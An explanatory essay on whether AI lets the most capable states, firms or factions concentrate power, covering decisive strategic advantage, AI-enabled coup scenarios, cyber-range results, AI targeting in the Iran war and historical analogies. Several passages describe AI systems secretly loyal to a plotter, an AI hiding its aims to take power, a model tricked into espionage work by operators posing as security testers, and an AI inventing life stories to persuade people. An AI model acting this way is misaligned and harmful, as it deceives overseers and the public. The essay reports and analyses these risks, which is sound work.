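# AI, Aggression and the Concentration of Power: Would the Most Capable Actors Gain the Most?

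## What does it mean for technology to concentrate power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing programs, planning operations or interpreting images. As it improves, it could change who holds power. A state with much better AI than its neighbours might coerce or conquer them, and a small faction with the same advantage might seize its own country without many willing soldiers or officials. Scholars of international relations, economists and AI researchers disagree about who would benefit. The most capable actors might gain the most, or the technology might spread so fast, or favour attackers so strongly, that it mainly helps less capable ones.

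### Basic terms

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. Power can be military, economic or political, or it can consist of control over what people know and believe. It becomes more concentrated when one actor or a few actors gain a lasting increase in their share of it. Stead and Hobbs call this concentration "extreme" only if AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it. A state that used AI to annex one neighbour would have concentrated power, though it would fall well short of meeting these conditions.

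Aggression is the use or threat of force, including cyberattacks, to subjugate others or take what is theirs, whether across borders or within a country. By this definition, a president who uses the security services against the legislature is an aggressor, but a company that wins nearly every customer by selling a better product is not, however much power it gains.

A capable actor is a state, firm or group able to build or obtain the most advanced AI and put it to use. A well-intentioned actor is one that would not use superior power to subjugate others, though people disagree about who qualifies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one hope common among people who expect the winner of an AI race to dominate. They hope that democracies aligned with the United States will get ahead, then use their position to press everyone else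 into agreeing not to build such systems. Supporters regard this as restraint, but a government pressed this way might well regard it as subjugation, particularly if the offer were backed by a threat of force.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a more demanding definition, which requires AGI to outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both terms refer only to cognitive ability, so a system could meet either definition without controlling any factories or soldiers.

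Diffusion is the spread of a technology to followers through trade, copying, publication or theft. Deterrence means dissuading an attacker, either by threatening unbearable retaliation (punishment) or by making the attack likely to fail (denial). A technology can weaken deterrence without being a weapon. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, points out that three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines that are hard to find, so a large improvement in undersea sensing would put these countries' ability to retaliate in doubt.

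### Between countries and within them

Power can concentrate between countries, when one state's share of the world's power rises, or within a country, when a leader, faction or company gains at everyone else's expense. Either can happen peacefully or by force. A country can gain power peacefully if its economy far outgrows the rest. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that whoever quietly used AI to put fusion energy on the grid could own the world economy. A country can also gain power by force, through conquest or a threat credible enough to make conquest unnecessary. Within a country, a group can take power by force in a coup. Power can also concentrate there peacefully, in ways that can look benign at first. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its AI available to nearly everybody and still captures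 almost all of the economic benefit.

A country can gain a great deal of power over others while voters, courts and firms still share power within it, and a dictator can take over a weak country with little effect on the rest of the world. The early American monopoly on the atomic bomb illustrates the difference between a country gaining power and a group gaining power within it. In the online reading group discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have used its first few bombs to dominate the world. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace thought American domination plausible, but added that any small group inside the project would have found it hard to dominate anyone that way. Such a group would first have needed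 control of the country to use the bomb as leverage.

AI might make rulers less dependent on other people. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom could turn on them. Ordinary people have kept a stake in their societies because rulers needed their labour and military service. Stead and Hobbs argue that automation could erode both constraints. If so, the concentration of power among countries and the concentration of power within them may reinforce each other. Amadori and colleagues observe that a state which "wins" an AI race might not remain stable internally. A country's lead in AI is therefore weak evidence of how much power its citizens will have.

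### Where the worry came from

The worry predates the current AI industry. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was mainly about molecular nanotechnology, which means building machines and materials molecule by molecule, and its readers soon began to ask how such machines would affect the balance of power. In a paper on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, Mark Gubrud argued that if such machines were feasible, the world would ultimately need an integrated international security system, and that a policy of unilateral strength would lead towards the next world war.

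In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. He cited Drexler for the scenario in which one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology, and added that it could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. But a singleton need not begin in violence. On Bostrom's account, a democratic world republic would count, and so would a world whose cultures all converged on the same values.

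Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the lead itself a name. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. It differs from a singleton in that an actor could hold the advantage and decline to use it. As Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, sums up the argument, a single AI project might pull so far ahead of the others that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were. The mechanism rests on a simple relation:

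rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first, human developers supply the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system itself supplies most of it. Each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next one, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

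Bostrom was originally concerned with an AI project, and with an AI that might itself end up in charge. Later writers often apply the concept to states. Amadori and colleagues call this the "dominance doctrine" and break it into steps: automated AI research turns a small lead into a lead rivals cannot close, the leader's AI then designs and runs new military technology, and the leader can neutralise its opponents with few resources and little risk. The doctrine also requires that the leader stay in control of its own AI. People who reject that assumption mostly expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment, while a third group expects AI to replace much human labour without giving anybody military supremacy.

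Complete domination is a demanding standard. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that whether a technology is sufficient depends on the holder's circumstances, so one that would have been enough in the year 1000 might achieve little today. It adds that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can ruin a rival and still be unable to govern it.

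Robin Hanson, an economist, rejects the premise of this scenario. He argues, in a passage Brundage quotes, that intelligence means being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to overtake the whole world. Arithmetic from Grace's reading group also suggests that this would be hard. The group discussed a claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One participant replied that this was too strict, because a project could aim to beat only the world's armies, or could steal. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, answered that even a 10,000-fold rise (to ten trillion dollars) would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a government was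 far more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with plundering the world. But he allowed that if the value of AI research jumped suddenly and without warning, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Christiano thus accepts that a fast enough change would produce a decisive advantage, and his disagreement with Bostrom is largely about how abrupt the change would be.

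### Three meanings of "gain the most"

Suppose for simplicity that one number could capture an actor's power, though none can. A is the leader, B a strong follower and C a minor state. AI makes all three more powerful.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| A's power | 10 | 30 |
| B's power | 5 | 20 |
| C's power | 1 | 2 |
| A's margin over B | 5 | 10 |
| Ratio of A to B | 2 : 1 | 1.5 : 1 |
| Ratio of A to C | 10 : 1 | 15 : 1 |
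| Joint share of A and B | 94% | 96% |

A makes the largest absolute gain, 20 points against B's 15. B makes the largest relative gain, because its power quadruples while A's triples, and this reduces A's lead over B from 2:1 to 1.5:1. Whether the most capable actor or the runner-up gained the most therefore depends on whether gains are measured in absolute or relative terms.

Which measure matters depends on what the power is for. If A cares about its own wealth or health, the absolute gain matters, and A may even welcome B's progress. If A and B might fight, much depends on how strength turns into victory. If A's chance of winning equals its share of their combined power, it falls from 10/15, or 67%, to 30/50, or 60%. If the outcome instead follows the margin between them, A is better off than before, since the margin has doubled. C is worse off on either assumption, because the two strongest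 actors now hold a slightly larger share of all power and A's ratio to C has grown by half. So the leader's relative lead over its nearest rival can shrink while the leading group pulls away from everyone else.

A gain can also end the competition, and whether it does depends more on thresholds than on totals. If B needs 15 points to make its retaliation against an attack unbearable, it could not deter A before AI but can afterwards, even though A made the larger absolute gain. If A instead rises only from 10 to 11, but the extra point gives it a reliable way to disarm B, that small gain ends the competition. A decisive strategic advantage is a gain of this kind that also lasts, which is why Bostrom's remark about preventing others from catching up is so important to the concept.

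Pruet and colleagues give an example of how such a threshold might arise. Some military and logistical situations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later. A planner who can reliably look ten decisions ahead will avoid a trap that springs at the eighth, but one who can look only six ahead will miss it. As AI helps one side plan further ahead, little changes until that side can see far enough to spot typical traps that its opponent cannot. It can then suddenly do things that were useless before. This argument is theoretical and not based on observations of any war, but it shows why steady progress in AI need not bring steady changes in power.

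### The parts of capability

An actor can also be capable at AI in different ways. It can invent advanced AI, obtain it from somebody else, deploy it at scale, or convert it into force, and each requires different resources. Invention takes researchers and a great deal of computing power (compute) for training. A customer, an ally or a thief can obtain a finished model without either. Anyone with suitable hardware can do the same when a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters others can download and alter. Deployment takes chips and electricity to run many copies, and organisations willing to change how they work. Converting AI into force takes armed services, weapons, training and someone with the authority to give orders.

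At the start of 2026, having large amounts of AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimated that the United States had more than five million specialised chips working on AI, enough to produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They suggest that either the models were not yet good enough or people had not worked out how to use them, much as factory owners first used electricity simply to replace a central source of mechanical power. Many of the security officials they interviewed regarded adoption as the decisive factor for armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. These are experienced people's judgements rather than measurements, but they give good reason to doubt that the country that invents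 the best AI will automatically become the most powerful.

AI development and military force are also mostly controlled by different organizations. Private companies build the leading models, and Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. These companies have no armies, and governments that do must buy, borrow or commandeer the models. The most capable actor may therefore be a government and a firm together, and which of them ends up controlling the other is a question about the concentration of power within a country.

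Even raw compute can be measured differently for different purposes. Pruet and colleagues propose two measures. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and when the capacity is ready. A country with a clear lead in output might still respond more slowly in a crisis than a rival that has fewer chips but has already linked them to its army and intelligence services. This could happen if the leading country's data centres belong to many firms with other customers.

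Some strengths, however, do occur together. Frontier models (the most advanced at a given time) have tended to improve in mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, and Pruet and colleagues infer that the group that reaches one threshold first may reach many first. Compute is also useful for both invention and deployment. But the pattern in frontier models is about what they can do, so it doesn't show who will adopt them fastest or turn them into weapons.

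### Who leads in late 2026

American companies lead in invention. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's models ranked highest in the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, followed by OpenAI's. Google, Meta and xAI also compete near the frontier. China is the main challenger, and its developers, including Xiaomi and DeepSeek, are especially strong in open-weight models. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February that only a few countries produce frontier models, although many groups are not far behind. They expect only the United States and perhaps China to reach the next important thresholds if doing so requires far more computing power than anyone has yet bought.

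The supply of hardware is even more concentrated. According to Stead and Hobbs, the American company NVIDIA had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. But TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. The United States therefore leads in designing chips, owning them and training models on them, but it depends on factories in Taiwan, which China claims, to make them.

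## How could AI make aggression easier, abroad and at home?

An aggressor needs people willing to use force, weapons for them, a way past the victim's defences, and enough information and planning to coordinate all of these. AI could make each of these easier to obtain. By late 2026 there was good evidence that it speeds up military targeting and cyberattacks. The most far-reaching claims, that it will replace soldiers and compress years of weapons research into months, remain projections.

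### Force that needs fewer willing people

Rulers depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and that advanced AI could remove it.

Military coups show how the check works. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained them using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid killing their own side and to end up with the winner, so each does what he expects the others to do. The plotters therefore try to make the coup look finished before it is. They seize a radio station and some important buildings, and announce that the senior generals support them. Sometimes they call the top commanders to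 a meeting and declare that everyone in the room has agreed. If nobody objects, the doubters take the silence as agreement and go along.

A coup can succeed even when most soldiers oppose it. Suppose a tenth of the army joins the plot and the rest prefer the old government. The loyal soldiers would win a fight only if they knew of each other's loyalty, and speaking up is dangerous while the outcome is in doubt. Soldiers' expectations of each other also protect established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in established democracies.

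In an executive coup, which is slower, an elected leader fills the courts and legislature with supporters until no check on their power remains, as Davidson thinks happened in Venezuela. The leader needs many helpers and has to give them an ideology, or at least a justification they can accept. Cooperation also matters after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed.

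Machines that replaced these people would do whatever their designers had trained them to do, so a plotter would no longer need to persuade an army. Partial automation might be enough. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10% of a military's AI systems served the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, much as a tenth of a human army can prevail over a hesitant majority. Resistance afterwards would also be harder, because strikes achieve little when machines can do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could eventually replace even his own supporters.

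Foreign wars also depend on willing people. A government needs recruits, soldiers who keep fighting, and a public that tolerates the casualties. An army of machines would reduce all three needs. Voters might still object to a war for other reasons, as with the American war against Iran, which began in February 2026 and made heavy use of AI. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November midterm elections.

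A ruler who no longer faced elections would not have this problem, so a coup at home could lead to aggression abroad. On AXRP, Davidson gave another reason to expect this. Power in the United States is divided among groups, some of which support trade, democracy and friendship with countries such as Britain, and its AI companies undercut one another when they sell to foreigners. Both limit how far the country would exploit a lead in AI. A dictator could overrule those groups and force the companies to charge the rest of the world as much as it could pay.

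By late 2026, AI had reduced the number of people needed behind the front line, though nothing like a robot army existed. American forces in Iran used the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir that contains Anthropic's AI model Claude. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian article relaying reporting by the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, says that about 20 people could do in hours the targeting work that once took 2,000 analysts weeks. These figures are second-hand and probably rough. But the analysts who prepare a strike are among the people who could object to it, so a cut anywhere near this size would leave fewer people in a position to do so.

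Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and hours before the bombing of Iran began, Trump told government agencies to stop using its technology within six months. The military kept using Claude in the meantime. According to a *Washington Post* report relayed in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), the administration could invoke its legal powers to keep the technology if Anthropic tried to cut off access before a replacement was ready. A company can object to how a government uses force, as an officer can, but a determined government may find it easier to compel or replace one company than an army of many people who might each refuse.

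### How an AI-enabled coup might unfold

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of a country by a small group relying on advanced AI. Forethought identifies three things that would make such a coup more likely: AI workforces that obey one leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

A head of state could ask for obedient AI without arousing suspicion. Presidents are often commanders-in-chief, and nobody expects today's drones to check whether an order is legal. Rules for when AI should refuse orders would also be hard to write. Laws, orders and ethical norms conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is. If designers don't specify what the AI should do in these cases, a system trained to follow both the law and the president might obey the president over the law.

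Like a human spy, an AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the army or ministry that used it while advancing somebody else's interests. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to arrange this, particularly once AI had taken over their researchers' work, because one compromised generation of systems could then build the same loyalty into the next. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover at present.

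Exclusive access means a few people have much better AI than everyone else for hacking, designing weapons or planning political strategy. Rising costs could drive most developers out of the market, or a government could merge the remaining ones for security. Inside a project, executives might withhold the most dangerous models from the public and most of their staff, but not from themselves. They could use such models to build weapons or break into an army's systems, even if the army had never bought AI from them.

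Forethought's "Project Prometheus" scenario combines all three. In 2030 the US government moves frontier AI development into one national project and gives its director, the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that Pentagon officials will weaponize the technology, and his AI adviser, which only he can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The military tests these systems, finds nothing wrong and installs them in drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

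Reeves's plan could fail if somebody discovered the hidden loyalty. Davidson told AXRP that such a loyalty would be very hard to conceal today, when models are unreliable and colleagues can inspect the records that training leaves. Even if nobody noticed it at first, somebody might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. Reeves avoids these risks only because his project is so far ahead that no outsider is competent to examine its work.

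Reeves also needs to control the equipment, which is probably the least plausible part of the story. Davidson expects an army to use hundreds of specialised systems to control different weapons, rather than identical robots running one program. He also expects contractors to review the designs and security staff to look for the sort of tampering a Chinese spy might attempt. He does not know whether a company's general-purpose model could make all these systems obey one person, and thinks it might be impossible. One could reply that Reeves needs only a fraction of the army, and that systems designed by a single project might share the same flaws. But this again assumes that one project supplies nearly everything.

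The AI might serve neither the country nor Reeves. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that an AI able to hide its loyalty from everyone else might also be hiding its real aims from the plotter. If the head of an AI company were 95% sure that it was not, a coup would still carry a 5% risk of helping the AI take over. People who run AI companies already seem to live well, so they would have a lot to lose. Davidson answered that a company about to deploy its model widely has already accepted most of this risk, and that training the model to serve its boss need not give it aims of its own. He agreed that a plotter would have to push AI into the military faster than rival companies did, and that anyone worried about losing control would hesitate to do so.

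Fear of the AI might therefore deter a careful plotter, though not a reckless or overconfident one. Either way, the public has little reason for comfort. Forethought warns that a coup using deceptive AI might well succeed for a while, until the AI took power from the people who staged it.

Opponents would have AI too, unless the plotters had exclusive access. If several groups had systems as good as Reeves's, they could use them to examine his work and warn the army. A president has less to fear from rivals with equally good AI, because they cannot install it on government-owned robots, and its judgment that an order is illegal has no authority over those robots.

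For this reason a president seems a more plausible plotter than Reeves. In the simplest version Davidson described on AXRP, tension with China leads the United States to rush military robots into service, the president insists that they follow the commander-in-chief, and the critics lose the argument. He can then order drones to clear a protest that soldiers would have refused to clear, and ignore one check on his power after another. He needs no hidden loyalties or brilliant AI strategist. Because he acts openly and claims at each step to be acting lawfully, there is no secret to expose. Davidson thinks this would plainly violate the purpose of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that its text forbids it.

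This version still requires robots that can do a soldier's job, and courts, legislators and officers who allow the president to control the robots. Competition with other states might explain the hurry. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe the Pentagon's new AI strategy and its plan to put Grok, a commercial language model, on classified networks. They warn that such competition can make military organisations less willing to evaluate and debate AI before they adopt it. But the software they are concerned about advises people rather than replacing them.

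Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He reached it by imagining a couple of uncertain steps at about 40% each. Two such steps would give 16%, and he wondered aloud whether to go higher still, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. The estimate shows little more than that he takes the threat seriously. Several of the safeguards he and his co-authors propose, such as buying military AI from more than one developer, would be worth considering even if the probability were much lower.

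### Faster weapons research and cheaper production

If Reeves could not subvert the army's weapons, he might try to build his own. Today, raising a private army takes many people and a long time, so the authorities would notice and shut it down. Forethought argues that AI could remove both obstacles by designing and manufacturing weapons quickly, without human workers who might reveal the plan.

Suppose that by 2030 AI systems needed no more computation than a human brain to do the same work. Forethought calculates that a leading company could then afford to run between 1 and 10 billion copies. Each could work day and night all year, about five times the hours of a human employee, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. In that case, a single project could put more intellectual effort into military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

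Making a weapon takes physical work as well as thinking. Suppose a new drone takes four years to design and another six to prototype, test and mass-produce. An AI that did the design work a hundred times faster would cut the total from ten years to just over six. Any further saving would have to come from speeding up the physical work. Forethought expects robots to do this eventually, and cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and might cost less than $1 once produced at scale. But it concedes that building robots that can match people at every task will require significant technical progress.

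Cheap robots would also make an arms build-up harder to recognise. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company that has automated its own research earns trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make a vast number of tiny drones and uses them to neutralise key officials. Until then, the factories are ordinary civilian ones. Factories this large would be visible because they use a lot of land, electricity and materials, but inspectors would have to judge what the factories could make as well as what they were making.

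All of this is projection. Davidson told AXRP that a coup using secretly built weapons relies on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. The Iran war shows that armies with better software still depend on weapons production. An army that can find targets in minutes still runs short of missiles if its factories take months to replace them. Maven takes weapon stocks into account in its recommendations, according to *Guardian* reporting relayed in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

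### Cyber operations

Researchers can more easily measure what AI can do against computer networks, because they can build a practice network and let a model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built two of these practice networks, called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as having about 20 machines in four sections. A successful attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment.

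The model starts with access to the network and then works alone. It may process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each attempt. In April 2026, as the institute reported in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". A newer version of the same model did better still in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

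| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never completed; average of 16 of 32 steps | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts; average of 22 steps | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

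These networks are much easier targets than a well-run real one. They have no defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. If the newer Mythos succeeds 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, two attempts give it an 84% chance of at least one success, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. On a defended network, however, a clumsy first attempt might alert the staff, who could then shut the intruder out. AISI concludes that the April model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once given access, but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones.

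Other tests support this caution. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested models on 1,148 simulated networks, and the best model failed on nearly half. Models still struggled when given more information about the task. The defence contractor Booz Allen did test models in a defended network, and it checked their claims against the security logs. Claude Mythos scored 80, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. But the score also included a separate exercise in finding software flaws, so it does not mean that the model broke in 80% of the time.

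The direction of change is clearer than the current level. AISI also gives models shorter, self-contained tasks and estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI does not yet know whether this jump is the start of a faster trend. The measure has also nearly reached its limit, because only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more and these two models solve almost all of them.

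Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

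The saving in labour is impressive, but the operators had to check Claude's results because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. They succeeded against only a handful of the 30 targets, although one government agency may be worth a great deal to a spy. Anthropic is the sole source for most of these details, and it could see only what happened on its own system.

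This episode also shows that an AI trained to refuse harmful work can be tricked into doing it. Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid such work, but the operators pretended to be security professionals testing a client's defences. People fall for such lies too, but members of a human team can discuss what they have been told, and one of them may become suspicious, whereas a lie that fools one copy of a model is likely to fool the others.

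Cyber operations would become a more direct means of conquest than stealing secrets if armies relied on autonomous weapons, because an intruder could then disable some of them and turn others on their owners. The more an army automates, the more damage such an attack could do. In a Forethought scenario, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking tools attacks his own military in this way and dissolves the legislature. Weaker attackers may also benefit, since open-weight models trailed the frontier by only four to seven months in AISI's tests.

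### Intelligence, planning and persuasion

The best-documented military use of AI is in finding targets. Maven, a US military system, combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other classified intelligence. More than 20,000 military personnel were already using it in May 2025, according to The Decoder. Before the attack on Iran, Maven proposed hundreds of targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a *Washington Post* account relayed by A News. It also assessed damage after strikes. One source told the newspaper that the system had turned weeks of planning into near-real-time decisions. The US had already used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Iran was the first large-scale war in which it used the model.

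American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every minute and a half. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 after a month. It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI, because the United States and Israel already had very powerful air forces and nobody has published a comparison with a similar campaign planned by hand. The claims about speed also come largely from unnamed people familiar with the programme. Still, the military's reluctance to stop using the system during a war suggests that commanders found it valuable.

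Speed leaves less time to catch mistakes. Early in the war, a missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 165 people, according to Iranian state media. Money.bg reports that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found an American cruise missile was probably responsible, and that people familiar with the inquiry blamed outdated coordinates. It is not clear what part AI played. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer nevertheless saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. David Leslie, an ethicist who has watched demonstrations of military AI, worries about "cognitive off-loading", in which people who approve a strike may feel detached from its consequences because a machine has done the thinking. They can still refuse to approve a strike, but are less likely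 to do so.

The pace of the bombing did not win the war either. Nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tanker operators dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He said targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but do not assess whether hitting them will achieve the war's aim. AI made it easier for the leading military power to start destroying things, but not much easier for it to impose its will.

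An AI that could answer Feldstein's question would be far more dangerous. Davidson expects this ability to arrive later than skill at programming or mathematics, where a computer can check an answer at once and a model can learn from millions of attempts. A political or military strategy plays out slowly among people who react to it, and it is often unclear why it worked. He suggested on the AXRP podcast that developers might draw lessons from history or train models in artificial environments, but he thought today's methods did little to teach strategy.

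Persuasion is easier for AI to learn, because its training text contains many conversations in which people change their minds. Davidson recalled a University of Zurich experiment in which an AI posted on a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. He remembered the AI being more persuasive than nearly all human participants, inventing moving stories about its own life and tailoring its arguments to each person. The researchers had broken the forum's rules, and Filan understood that they would not publish the study, so it is weak evidence of how well AI would persuade people in an election or a political crisis.

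A government could also use AI to watch people and build cases against them. Many governments already have legal powers that they lack the staff to use in full. Forethought points out that cheap AI labour could let a leader monitor far more citizens and enforce minor laws selectively against opponents. A system that reads documents and messages about as well as a junior official could do this if it were cheap enough to run in very large numbers.

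On Singh's theory, a plotter with a persuasive AI would only need to convince the officers that everyone else had already accepted the coup. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser, and a few conspirators hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad military support. The message would serve the same purpose as a broadcast from a captured radio station, but each officer would hear it privately from an adviser he had learned to trust. The plan would fail if enough officers had other ways of finding out what their colleagues thought, or knew that somebody might have tampered with the adviser.

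## Did the most capable actors gain most from earlier technologies?

Whoever invents a way to make force easier to use does not always gain most from it. The Chinese invented gunpowder weapons, but Europeans conquered much of the world with them. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not conquer any other country in that time. These cases can't establish what AI will do, but they suggest when a lead in technology gives an actor power over others.

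### Gunpowder and the European empires

In 900, western Europe was poor, violent and well behind the Muslim Middle East. By 1914, Europeans controlled or had once controlled 84% of the world's land. Industrial technology such as steam gunboats and repeating rifles can't explain all of this expansion. The economic historian Philip Hoffman points out in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that Europeans already held 35% in 1800, when industrialisation had scarcely begun in Britain and had yet to reach the rest of Europe.

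Firearms and volley fire, in which rows of soldiers take turns shooting while the others reload, both came from China. Chinese armies probably used volley fire in the late fourteenth century, about 200 years before European armies did. The Ottomans made excellent artillery in the early sixteenth century. Yet by the late seventeenth century both powers lagged behind western Europe, because Europeans kept improving the weapons faster than either could.

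Hoffman explains this with a model of a tournament. Two rulers can fight over a prize worth P. To compete at all, each must pay a fixed cost b for an army and a tax system. Each then commits some amount of resources z, and every unit has a political cost c, which is high if taxes are hard to raise. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the resources committed, so the first ruler can expect:

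P × z₁ ÷ (z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit a ruler commits costs him 1. Each ruler does best to commit 25, and each can expect to gain 25 before paying the fixed cost. If that cost is 10, both will fight. Now suppose the second ruler's political cost is 3 per unit. He would commit about 6 units against the first ruler's 19 and could expect to gain only about 6, less than the fixed cost. He therefore doesn't fight, and the first ruler takes the prize without spending anything on fighting.

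In Hoffman's account, rulers who fought learned from their mistakes, so heavy spending on war led to better weapons. Western Europe had several rulers who faced similar political difficulty in raising money, and none could get rid of the others. In the 1780s Britain spent 12% of its national income on war and France more than 7%, both well over twice China's share. China was so much larger than its neighbours that for long periods they had little hope of beating it, so the strongest state in the region had less reason to improve its weapons. However, frequent war was not enough to make a region lead in innovation. India had plenty of war in the eighteenth century and its rulers quickly adopted new weapons, but most of the innovations came from the West.

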